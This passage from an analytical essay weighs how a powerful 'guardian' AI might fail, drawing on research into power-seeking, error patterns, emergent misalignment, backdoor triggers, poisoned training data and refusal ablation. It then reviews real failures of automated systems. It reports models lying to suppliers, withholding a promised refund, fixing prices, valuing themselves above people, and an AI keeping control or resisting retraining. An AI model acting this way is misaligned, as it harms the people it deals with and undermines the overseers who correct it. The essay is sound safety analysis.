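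Tarsney is more sympathetic to the idea that agents have a default tendency to seek power, but finds that it is often of little use for predicting what they will do. He assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and values a position by the best prospect it offers. If each of two positions offers prospects that the other lacks, which one is better depends on the agent's goals, so knowing that it wants power is not enough to predict which it will choose. This uncertainty disappears as the agent approaches absolute power, because a position from which it could bring about any outcome is at least as good as any other, whatever its goals are.

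That makes the argument more worrying for a guardian than for most AIs, because people would already have given it nearly absolute power. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow tests similar claims with decision theory and is more sceptical. Thorstad explains that Gallow finds some tendency for agents to keep their options open, but argues that disempowering people might close options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. A guardian might therefore tolerate people but still refuse to give up control.

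Goertzel's AI Nanny would face that choice when its 200 years ran out. If its goals were intact, it would hand over power because the handover was one of them. If a fault had changed its goals during those two centuries, it could have kept doing its job, and the change might have gone unnoticed. But handing over power would now prevent it from achieving most of its goals, so people would most need a ready backup on the date of the handover.

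## Experiments on how AI models err and what damage does to their goals

Nobody can test a guardian AI before building one, but researchers can measure how today's AI models fail. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model that errs tends to repeat one mistake or make a different one each time. A repeated mistake might come from a wrong goal, and a guardian with a wrong goal could be a coherent adversary. Scattered mistakes look more like confusion, which would usually cause only a partial failure in a guardian.

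### Repeated and scattered mistakes

Suppose somebody puts the same question to a model many times. The model's error then has two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the gap between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the spread of its answers around that average. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high has bias, while one that shows a different weight each time has variance. Hägele and colleagues divide the variance by the total error to get error-incoherence, which is 0% when every run makes the same mistake and 100% when the mistakes cancel out on average.

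For example, a model with a bias² of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10 has a total error of 0.40 and an error-incoherence of 25%. A better model might have a bias² of 0.02 and a variance of 0.06, which gives a total error of 0.08 and an error-incoherence of 75%. The better model is steadier, because its variance is lower, but its error-incoherence is higher because its bias fell even further.

The measure has an odd property on a single pass-or-fail test. If a model passes with probability *p*, its bias² is (1 − *p*)² and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*). These add up to 1 − *p*, so

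error-incoherence = *p*(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*) = *p*.

A model that passes a test nine times in ten has an error-incoherence of 90%, whether it fails the tenth time from confusion or because it chose to sabotage the work. Across many tests, the figure is low only if most of the failures are on tests that the model almost never passes.

### What makes mistakes scatter

In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The models answered multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, repaired faults in real software, and answered questions about topics such as being switched off. Each model attempted each question or repair at least 30 times. On the multiple-choice questions, the models could give a probability for every option, so an unsure model did not have to guess.

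The clearest result is that, on every task and in every model, mistakes became more scattered as the model reasoned for longer or took more actions. Because hard questions take longer and produce more mistakes of every kind, Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones, but their mistakes were far more scattered. In an extreme case, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two answers almost every time it was asked the same question about being disconnected.

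A guardian would have to act for years, so this result gives some reason to expect confusion from it, but it could reduce the confusion by averaging several answers to the same question. When Hägele and colleagues did this with o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and the bias did not change. If the better model in the example averaged six answers, its variance would drop from 0.06 to 0.01 and its error-incoherence from 75% to 33%. A guardian could use this method to choose a vaccine, but it could not average physical actions such as missile launches. The remaining mistakes would mostly be repeated ones, so good engineering could leave a guardian with fewer failures but a larger share of them systematic.

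On easy questions, larger models made more consistent mistakes than smaller ones. On the questions that needed the most reasoning, this trend usually disappeared or reversed, because larger models had much less bias but only a little less variance. On the general-knowledge test, the trend reversed for Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3, but not for Meta's Llama 3.

In an artificial test, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million adjustable numbers, to imitate a program that moves downhill to the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Each network then took 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger networks finished closer to the bottom, and their bias shrank much faster than their variance, so they learned the right goal before they learned to pursue it consistently. If guardians developed in the same order, an immature one would have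 roughly the right goal and pursue it clumsily, which is the failure people with a backup should hope for. But each network had only one goal to learn, and its trainers could specify that goal exactly.

### Whether scattered mistakes are reassuring

The idea behind these experiments comes from an informal survey by Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who later worked on them. Five colleagues in neuroscience and machine learning ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a single consistent set of goals explains the behaviour. The cleverer entities in each category tended to rank as less coherent. The colleagues largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may not have been judging the same thing. Sohl-Dickstein presents the survey as a pilot and suggests that clever creatures might seem incoherent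 only because people find their plans harder to follow.

Even if the finding is right, an incoherent guardian could still be dangerous. In a LessWrong discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a commenter points out that the argument seems to need the premise that a stronger agent can harm a weaker one only if it is also more coherent. That premise is false, since people are less single-minded than most animals and have still driven many species to extinction. Sohl-Dickstein accepts part of this point, suggesting that an agent's effective ability is roughly its total ability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. By that measure, an agent with 1,000 units of ability that applies only a fifth of them has 200 to use, while an agent with 100 units that applies half has 50.

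*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, another LessWrong post, criticizes the newer experiments on the grounds that error-incoherence has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. An almost perfect model, with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, could still score above 99% on error-incoherence. The critic also calls the claim about model size selective. On four of the five groups of general-knowledge questions, error-incoherence fell as Gemma 3 models got larger, and it rose only slightly on the hardest group. The critic thinks none of these results support conclusions about a superintelligence, which might behave well throughout its tests because it was waiting for an opportunity.

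In a reply below the critique, one of the researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. The researcher also said that the team had measured only whether errors agree across separate runs, not whether the errors within one run agree with each other. The measure is called "incoherence" in the conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* and "error-incoherence" in the revised paper. The blog post used to present the results as evidence that future failures may look like industrial accidents, and now presents them as "a piece of evidence". A later reply included an apology for how hastily the team had written the post.

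But the later reply also defended the paper. It said that larger models do not reliably make more consistent mistakes, and that the effect of length is very robust. It argued that measured trends in AI have often held from toy systems up to large ones, so they should predict a superintelligence's behavior better than thought experiments do. It also argued that the almost perfect model would be the better one to face, because any unintended goals would differ between copies and change over time.

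This last argument is good if a guardian consists of many copies, since copies with different wrong goals would get in each other's way, but it is much weaker for a single guardian. If thirty guardians in thirty separate worlds each settled on a different wrong goal in the first week and pursued it for a century, their mistakes would differ widely from world to world, but every world would face a coherent adversary. A commenter on the critique doubts that such an AI would be stable, because one that chose its goal at random could lose track of it and choose another the next day. That may be true of a model that forgets everything between conversations, but a guardian that stored its goals with error correction would not forget them.

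Another commenter notes that unpredictability is sometimes the best strategy. Good rock-paper-scissors players vary their moves on purpose, and a guardian hunting for survivors would vary its patrols. The experiments are therefore useful evidence that models get confused on long tasks, but weak evidence about how often a guardian would become an adversary.

### Consistent preferences and weak motives

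Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether models are coherent in their preferences, rather than in their mistakes, and found more coherence in larger models. They gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which outcome each model would prefer. The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. They presented every pair in both orders to allow for models that favour whichever option comes first.

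They then tried to fit all of a model's choices with one set of scores. Each outcome *x* gets an average score *μ*ₓ and a spread *σ*ₓ, and the chance that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²) ),

where Φ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If *x* scores 1, *y* scores 0 and both have a spread of 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 92% of the time. A good fit means that the choices reflect a single underlying ranking. Mazeika and colleagues found that the fit improved with size, and that larger models also had firmer preferences. They counted cycles too, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three, but the largest models produced one less than 1% of the time.

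Some preferences were alarming, including some models' valuing themselves above people. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models develop value systems that nobody intended. A guardian with such a system would have one of the things it needs to be a coherent adversary.

This doesn't contradict the results on error-incoherence, because a model can have a steady ranking of outcomes and still make scattered mistakes in a long calculation. But later tests suggest that the rankings are less solid than they seemed. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 statements from the same list and wrote six variations of each, three weaker and three stronger, to form a "ladder". One ladder runs from a person feeling a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes up to the same person feeling happier than ever before. A model that values happiness should choose a higher rung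 over a fixed alternative at least as often as it chooses a lower rung over that same alternative.

*Incoherent Values?*, a summary from MINT, the laboratory that ran the study, reports that models picked the better of two outcomes 97.3% of the time when both came from the same ladder, a series ordered from worse to better. When the models compared the outcomes with fixed alternatives instead, their choices put only 59.5% of the ladders in the right order. For example, when GLM-4.5 weighed a person's happiness against saving one alligator, it chose the person less often at two points where the happiness increased.

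The test is strict in that one small dip among seven rungs counts as a failure, but lenient in that a model passes if it always picks the person, however happy that person is. Larger models did not consistently do better. With reasoning switched on, the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini passed 74.3% of the time and the full GPT-5.4 passed 58.6%. Reasoning helped much more, raising the pass rate of the smallest model in that family from 25.3% to 58.2%. If reasoning makes values more coherent, a guardian that reasons constantly might have more coherent values than these tests suggest, even though its mistakes grow more scattered as it reasons.

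An AI with a consistent ranking of outcomes can be an adversary only if the ranking also affects its behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first confirmed that each model had a consistent ranking, which predicted about 94% of its other choices. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant proposals, translations and reports on technical failures for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. The model ranked that outcome high in some cases and low in others. Other AI models judged the entries without knowing which kind of outcome each was written for.

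The entries written for a favoured outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could try harder, because a plain instruction to do so produced the better entry 76.8% of the time. When a win would fund something generally harmful, their entries won only 40.5% of comparisons against entries with no sponsor.

So a ranking that appears in a questionnaire may not motivate anything. This is somewhat reassuring about today's models, though Zhou and Ackerman tested short writing tasks, not long projects in which a model has to choose what to do next. Training had probably taught the models to avoid harmful causes, and they did worse work for those causes without openly refusing. If a guardian's idea of harm became corrupted, the same habit could look like slow degradation.

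### From meltdowns to price-fixing

Long projects show more clearly how a model fails when it has to look after something. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) puts models in charge of a simulated vending machine. The model starts with $500, pays $2 a day for its spot, orders stock by email and sets the prices. Each step is simple, but the model has to keep the business going for months.

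The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ended with about $2,200 on average, more than twice as much as the human who tried the same task. But every model had runs that collapsed, in which it forgot orders or assumed that goods had arrived when they hadn't, and rarely recovered. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided that the business had closed, noticed that it was still being charged the daily fee, and tried to report this to the FBI as a cybercrime. The collapses did not coincide with the model's working memory filling up, so simple forgetting does not explain them.

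If a guardian failed like this, it would be an unusually frightening partial failure. People could easily mistake a machine that sends furious messages and makes accusations for an enemy. But the model had no plan, and its delusion did not adapt to anything an opponent did. The right response would have been to stop it and restart it from an earlier state.

A year later, in February 2026, Andon Labs, the company behind the benchmark, reported different failures by Claude Opus 4.6 on a harder version. The model was told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance after a simulated year, and it turned $500 into about $8,000. It also lied to suppliers about its other dealings, promised a customer a refund and decided not to pay it, and organised price-fixing when it competed against other machines. These are failures of honesty, and they required competence. The model kept pursuing its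 aim throughout the year and treated others as means to it.

Broader measurements confirm that models now stay on course for much longer. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reports a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that a model completes in half of attempts. It was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, although a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves wrong by more than a factor of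 two in either direction.

A guardian AI needs to succeed much more than half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring the horizon for 99% success would take many more tasks, and very short ones, but that it probably follows a similar trend. If the chance of failure is the same in every hour of work, a model that completes half of the tasks that take a person 27 hours would complete 99% of those that take about 23 minutes. If that 23-minute figure also doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in a little under four years. This estimate is crude, but it suggests that confusion on long tasks may be temporary.

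Judgement is improving less evenly. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model heavily on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but a computer can't check a guardian's hardest decisions, such as whether a laboratory is making a medicine or a weapon. A guardian might therefore become very reliable at carrying out plans before it became reliable at choosing them.

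Hägele and colleagues give a reason to expect such a shift. They divide bias into a part that comes from a model missing the goal its trainers set and a part that comes from the trainers setting the wrong goal. Greater capability should reduce the first part and the variance, but it doesn't correct the second part. In an example with invented numbers, a model's error consists of 0.09 from variance, 0.03 from missing its training goal and 0.01 from a badly chosen goal, so its error-incoherence is 69%. After five rounds of improvement that each halve only the first two figures, the total error is about 0.014 and the error-incoherence about 20%. The model now fails about a tenth as often, but most of its remaining error comes from competently pursuing the wrong goal.

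The vending machine results fit this pattern. The early model lost track of its goal, and the later one pursued a carelessly worded goal too well. Two versions of one simulation are weak evidence of a general trend, and the instruction to do whatever it took encouraged bad behaviour. Even so, partial failures may make up a smaller share of failures in more capable guardians. Better self-repair could have the same effect.

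### Damage to the network

All of these models were working as their developers had built them. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when part of the network is damaged, and found that a language model can depend on a single number. Llama-7B has about seven billion weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets. When Yu and colleagues changed one particular weight to zero, the model could no longer write sensible text, and its answers to multiple-choice questions became no more accurate than guessing. Removing thousands of other unusually large weights had little effect.

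The crucial weight, in an early layer, produces one very large signal that passes through the rest of the network. This signal seems to lower the probability of very common words such as "the", and without it those words dominate the model's output.

A guardian that lost such a weight would be useless, but it would have no new goal. The effect on people would be much like that of a halt, except that the machine might keep issuing meaningless orders. Anyone with a clean copy of the weights could easily repair it. The accident is also unlikely, because Yu and colleagues found no more than six of these weights in any model. A random error in a model of this size would hit one of them about once in a billion times.

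This evidence is relevant to the fear that a cosmic ray might reverse a guardian AI's goals. A neural network doesn't store its goals in a separate file that could be corrupted, and nobody has found a single weight that would make a kind network cruel if it changed. There are far more ways for random damage to make a network incompetent than to make it competently hostile.

Deliberate damage is more worrying than random damage. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models and found in each a pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals of harmful requests. When they edited a model's weights to prevent this pattern, the model stopped refusing but kept almost all of its other abilities. Random damage would almost never produce exactly this edit, because the edit changes a great many weights in a coordinated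 way, but an attacker with access to the weights could make it in an afternoon.

### A reward with the wrong sign

A reversed sign has in fact redirected a model, though the fault was in its training. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI describe how they trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write text that people liked. Human raters compared samples, a second network learned to predict their ratings, and GPT-2 then learned to earn high predicted ratings. To keep the text natural, the researchers subtracted a penalty whenever it strayed too far from what the original model would have written. In simplified form, GPT-2 tried to maximise

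*r* − *β* · *D*,

where *r* is the predicted rating, *D* is the distance from ordinary text and *β* sets the strength of the penalty.

One day a change to the code introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. If the whole expression had changed sign, it would have become −*r* + *β* · *D*. GPT-2 would then have earned points for straying from ordinary text, and would have learned to produce gibberish. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. The second reversal undid the first for that term and left

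−*r* − *β* · *D*.

GPT-2 was now being trained to get the lowest possible rating while still writing natural English. The researchers had told the raters to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The team was asleep while this happened and discovered it only after the training had finished.

The case is small and old, and GPT-2 had no power to do harm, but it shows that competent programmers do make the reversed-sign mistake in Yampolskiy's and Tomasik's examples. One reversal would have broken the model, but two left it fluent and optimized for what people disliked most. This was possible because the second network had learned what the raters hated as well as what they liked. That supports the advice on Arbital to keep any description of the worst outcomes out of an early AI.

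### Bad training that spreads

Training can also corrupt a model without any bug. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers requests for programming help with insecure code and doesn't mention the security holes. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, it gave hostile or harmful answers about 20% of the time, including suggestions that AIs should enslave people. The original GPT-4o gave none. A version of the study published in *Nature* in 2026 reports rates as high as 50%.

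In one comparison, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class about security, and the model learned to write the same code without becoming hostile. The hostility therefore apparently came from the deceit implied by the original examples, not from the insecure code itself. In another version, the examples contained insecure code only when a certain trigger appeared in the request, and the resulting model behaved normally until somebody used the trigger. A guardian with this fault could pass every test whose designers did not know the trigger.

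How competent the models remained depended on their training. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner and colleagues (2025) note that an open model trained on insecure code gave coherent answers only 67% of the time. When they instead trained models on bad medical advice, reckless financial tips and dangerous sports, up to 40% of the answers were misaligned and 99% were coherent. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion weights, which is tiny by current standards.

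These models are not yet coherent adversaries. Expressing a wish to rule humanity is much easier than pursuing one, and a model that gives a hostile answer to a question one time in five is not consistently hostile. By the pass-or-fail calculation, its error-incoherence on that question is 80%, so its hostility would count as mostly scattered error. This is another reason not to treat a high incoherence score as reassuring.

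The damage can also be easy to repair. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, traced it largely to an internal pattern, strengthened by the bad examples, that resembles a villainous character. A few hundred good examples restored normal behaviour. This would help a repair crew, provided that the crew notices the fault early and the guardian lets itself be retrained. An AI Nanny with a strong inhibition against changes to its goals might not allow retraining.

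Screening the training material would be better still, but it isn't a complete defence. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues told Claude to write training data that would pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly through fiction and role-play. This was a deliberate stress test, and ordinary training data is less likely to contain such material. But a guardian would have enemies, and a rival AI could write thousands of harmless-looking stories for it to learn from.

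### Which faults redirect a guardian

In these cases, a fault redirects a model when something preserves its competence while its aims change. In GPT-2, the penalty for unnatural text preserved that competence. In the emergent misalignment experiments, the new training was brief and left most of the model's knowledge intact. Losing a crucial weight did not change what the model had learned to value, but there was no further training to restore its ability to act on those values.

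Accidents to a finished network mostly degrade it, while mistakes in training can redirect it. But a training bug can also produce gibberish, as the reversed-reward bug would have done with only one reversal, and a skilled attacker can redirect a finished network by editing it. This evidence all comes from language models far less capable than a guardian. A guardian that repaired accidental damage by retraining itself might also turn that damage into a training mistake.

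A guardian with fixed weights would therefore be more likely to suffer a partial failure than one that kept learning, although it would slowly fall behind new threats. If it has to learn, people could train it in scheduled steps. Before each step, they would store a copy where the guardian could not alter it. They would then keep the previous version running while they tested the new one, before it took over. Somebody should also be awake during the training.

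## Failures of automated protective systems and what people did about them

Experiments on AI models show how a machine goes wrong, but not how the people who depend on it respond. The best evidence of their response comes from automated systems that already protect people, such as missile defences, autopilots and security software. Some have failed badly, and investigators or operators have recorded what happened, often minute by minute. These systems were nothing like a superintelligence, but their failures tested human fallbacks under real conditions.

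### A clock that ran slow

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery that should have intercepted it never fired. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US General Accounting Office, traced the failure to a rounding error.

When the Patriot's radar detected a possible missile, its computer used the missile's speed and the time of the last detection to work out where to look next. It then ignored everything outside that area. The computer counted time in tenths of a second and had to convert the count into seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, and the computer could hold only 24 bits of it, so each tenth came out short by about 0.000000095 of a second. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths, the clock was wrong by

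3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

Because a Scud flies so fast, this error moved the search area by 687 metres. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, and after about 20 hours the error was already large enough to make it miss a Scud.

The designers expected the Patriot to face slower targets in Europe and to move every few hours, so they did not plan for such long runs. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. A restart every eight hours would have taken up about 0.3% of the battery's time.

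On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army received Israeli data showing that the Patriot's search area shifted by 20% after eight hours of running. The system loses its target at a shift of 50%, and the shift grows in proportion to time, so the Army could easily have calculated a limit of 20 hours. According to GAO, Army officials did not do so because they assumed that other crews never ran the system for so long. On 21 February they warned crews about "very long run times" without saying how long that meant. They had also corrected the software, but the new version did not reach Dhahran until 26 February, the day after the attack.

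The crew therefore had a quick and easy remedy, and lacked only a number they could use to decide when to apply it. People who depend on a slowly degrading guardian could be in the same position. The Israelis had the data because they had attached recorders to their Patriots. American commanders refused to do so because they feared that a recorder might shut the system down. Their fear was understandable in wartime, but their dependence on the system kept them from checking it.

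### Alarms that officers did not believe

Missile-warning systems have made the opposite mistake, reporting attacks that nobody had launched. On 9 November 1979, the computers of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, showed a mass missile attack. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) attributes this to somebody accidentally putting simulated data into the live system. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, the news woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, who was about to call President Carter when he learned the alarm was false. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that NORAD took three minutes to recognise and correct the error.

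On 3 June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip put false signs of an attack on screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers. The same chip caused another false alarm three days later, during a test. According to Time, B-52 crews started their engines.

Officers could recover from these errors because the faults were in the computers that processed the warnings. The radars and satellites had detected no attack, and people could check them directly. For doubtful cases, NORAD also had a "threat assessment conference," in which senior officers decided whether a threat was real. GAO lists five of these conferences between October 1979 and June 1980, two of which did not involve a computer fault. In one, a radar reported a falling rocket body as a launch, and in the other, a real Soviet missile, fired in training, seemed to be heading for the United States. GAO considered the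 three computer failures preventable, but thought that false reports of launches could occur again because no system can allow for every exception.

Starting a bomber's engines is easy to undo. According to Time, Defense Secretary Harold Brown assured Carter in a memo that nobody would take an irretrievable step on ambiguous computer data. But GAO testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Repairing the chip problem and the test procedures cost more than $16 million.

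On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported first one American missile and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, though he later admitted that he had not been certain. He explained that a real first strike would have used far more than five missiles, that he did not trust the new system, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He had no time to inspect the system, so he relied partly on his understanding of how a rational enemy would attack. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket exhaust.

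The officers' scepticism was reasonable, because most alarms about a very rare event are false, as the earlier calculation showed. But these cases cannot show how reliably people overrule a machine, because if somebody had believed one of the alarms and launched a nuclear attack, there might be nobody left to study the case.

### Four minutes over the Atlantic

A fallback that depends on human skill can fail even when the fault is small. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode with less protection against a stall. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. The BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, published its final report in 2012.

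The captain was resting, and two copilots were in charge. The one at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet and lost speed. Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, a stall warning began and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Neither copilot mentioned it. When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the disconnection, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. It hit the sea less than three minutes later, killing all 228 people on board.

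The original fault made one speed display wrong for 29 seconds, and the last display to recover was wrong for at most 61 seconds. When the BEA simulated the first minute without any pilot input, the aircraft rolled gradually to the left but stayed at nearly the same pitch and altitude, so the crew could have done better in that minute by doing almost nothing.

Both copilots were licensed, and the more experienced one had 6,547 flying hours. But neither had practised manual flying at high altitude, or the procedure for unreliable airspeed at that height. The cockpit displayed no clear message that the speed readings disagreed. The stall warning was also confusing, because it stopped whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots and the computers rejected the data behind it. At one point the pilot correctly lowered the nose, and the warning started again.

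Other crews had coped with the same problem. In thirteen similar events studied by the BEA, pilots generally concentrated on the flight path, keeping a normal cruising attitude or descending. A sudden handover is therefore survivable, but it is dangerous to rely on people to take over a machine's usual task without warning. The BEA concluded that aviation's safety planning relied on crews first controlling the aircraft and then diagnosing the fault. This crew lost control at once, which made diagnosis impossible.

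Even if everyone in a town knew how to run its power station, they might damage it in the first minute after a guardian stopped. Designers could make the guardian hand over one function at a time and leave machinery in a state that stays safe for an hour without intervention. The BEA also recommended that pilots train with an element of surprise, because they already knew the standard exercises well. Unannounced drills would help a guardian's human backups for the same reason.

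### A protector that disabled what it protected

CrowdStrike sells security software called Falcon, which watches computers for signs of intrusion. On Windows, it loads early as the computer starts, so that malicious programs cannot load first. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes one such error. Part of Falcon compared activity on the computer with patterns that the company sent out in frequent updates. One kind of pattern was defined to use 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. Nobody noticed for months because the tests and earlier updates accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never read it. On 19 July 2024, an update required the program to check that input, which made it read past the end of its list and crash Windows.

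According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), staff trusted the update because a stress test had gone well in March, earlier updates of the same kind had worked, and an automatic checker had approved it. But the checker also expected 21 inputs, so it contained the same mistake it should have caught. CrowdStrike normally released new versions of the program in stages, but it sent pattern updates to everyone at once to respond quickly to new threats.

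The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then it had affected 8.5 million devices, according to *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft* (Doan and Day, 2024). Withdrawing it did not repair computers that had already crashed. Many of them could not stay on long enough to receive a correction over the internet, so somebody had to go to each of these machines.

Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, detected disruption at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals they monitored. About 58% of the disrupted services recovered within six hours, but about 8% took more than two days. They measured this by checking which systems responded over the internet, so they could not establish how many patients were harmed.

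*Resilience in the Face of Disruption* (Dennis, Evans and colleagues, 2025) gives a first-hand account from ECU Health, a group of nine hospitals in North Carolina. The 8,647 crashes affected about 60% of the group's devices. Restarting fixed most of them, but 729 needed hands-on repair. Typically, a technician started the computer in a restricted "safe mode" and deleted the faulty file.

The usual technical staff needed help to do this from clinical informaticists, who work between the medical and computing departments and had picked up useful skills from other teams. The informaticists phoned every unit and put sticky notes on machines that somebody had already reported. The hospitals kept treating patients, and most devices were working again within 24 hours. The group was also lucky that the update arrived just after midnight, when many of the servers that deliver patient records were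 not in use.

By comparison, Dennis and colleagues cite an average of more than 24 days on emergency procedures when a successful cyberattack forces a hospital to use them. The comparison is unfair because it sets one well-prepared group against an average, but attacks plausibly do take longer to recover from. Staff knew which file to delete after the faulty update, whereas after an attack they have to find out what the intruder changed and whether the intruder is still in the system.

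### A fault that looked like an attack

Some staff at ECU Health had read on social media that the crashes might be a cyberattack, and calmed down when colleagues told them the real cause. During a failure on 18 November 2025, experts at Cloudflare, which delivers and protects a large share of the world's web traffic, also wrongly suspected a cyberattack, despite having far better information. The company published an account of the failure (Cloudflare, 2025).

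Cloudflare uses machine learning to distinguish human visitors to websites from bots. The model relies on a file of traits to look for, and Cloudflare sends a new version of the file to its whole network every few minutes. A change to a database's permissions caused the database to list many traits twice, which pushed the file over a limit of 200 traits. The program that read the file crashed, and visitors to Cloudflare customers' websites saw error pages.

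Engineers suspected an attack because the network kept recovering and then failing again, which is unusual for an internal fault. The database was producing a new file every five minutes, but only some of its machines had received the change, so each file was good or bad at random. Cloudflare's public status page also went down, although it ran on another company's equipment. This was a coincidence, but it led some engineers to think an attacker was targeting both the network and the status page. They were already worried about a recent series of very large attacks.

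This complicates the working test of hostility, which looks for failures that respond to countermeasures. Cloudflare's failure kept changing, but the changes followed the database's five-minute schedule, whatever the engineers did. People who suspect a guardian is hostile should therefore record exactly when they act and when its behaviour changes. They should also sometimes do nothing, to see whether it changes anyway.

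It took the engineers more than two hours from the first errors to become confident that the file was to blame. They then needed less than an hour to stop producing new files, test an old one and send it to the whole network. Most traffic was flowing again about three hours after the failure began, and everything worked by the evening.

The same bad file crashed the newer version of Cloudflare's software. An older version, which some customers still used, kept running but scored every visitor as a bot, so websites that blocked bots turned real people away.

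Some customers wanted to change their settings during the outage, but the login page for the control panel relied on a Cloudflare product that was also failing. People must be able to switch a guardian's machinery to manual control without relying on the guardian's permission system.

Improvised workarounds can leave gaps for a real attacker. Krebs on Security (2025), a security news site, published questions for organisations to ask after the outage, such as whether staff had moved work to personal devices or opened new accounts "just for now". During the CrowdStrike outage, CISA's *Widespread IT Outage Due to CrowdStrike Update* (2024), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, warned that criminals were already using the confusion to trick people into giving away information. An accidental failure may therefore soon involve attackers as well.

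CrowdStrike and Cloudflare both sent updates everywhere quickly because attackers change their methods quickly. A guardian would be under the same pressure, and an error in any such update could disable it everywhere. Sending each update to one region first would reduce that risk but leave the other regions exposed to a new threat for longer. Fixing one error also does not prevent the next. ThousandEyes, which monitors networks, notes that Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December, less than three weeks after the earlier one.

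### An attack that a backup survived

In June 2017, malicious software called NotPetya hit the shipping company Maersk. It had spread from an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and Western governments attribute the attack to the Russian military. The software displayed a ransom demand but had no working way to restore the data it had scrambled, so anyone who mistook the attack for ordinary extortion and paid would not have recovered their data.

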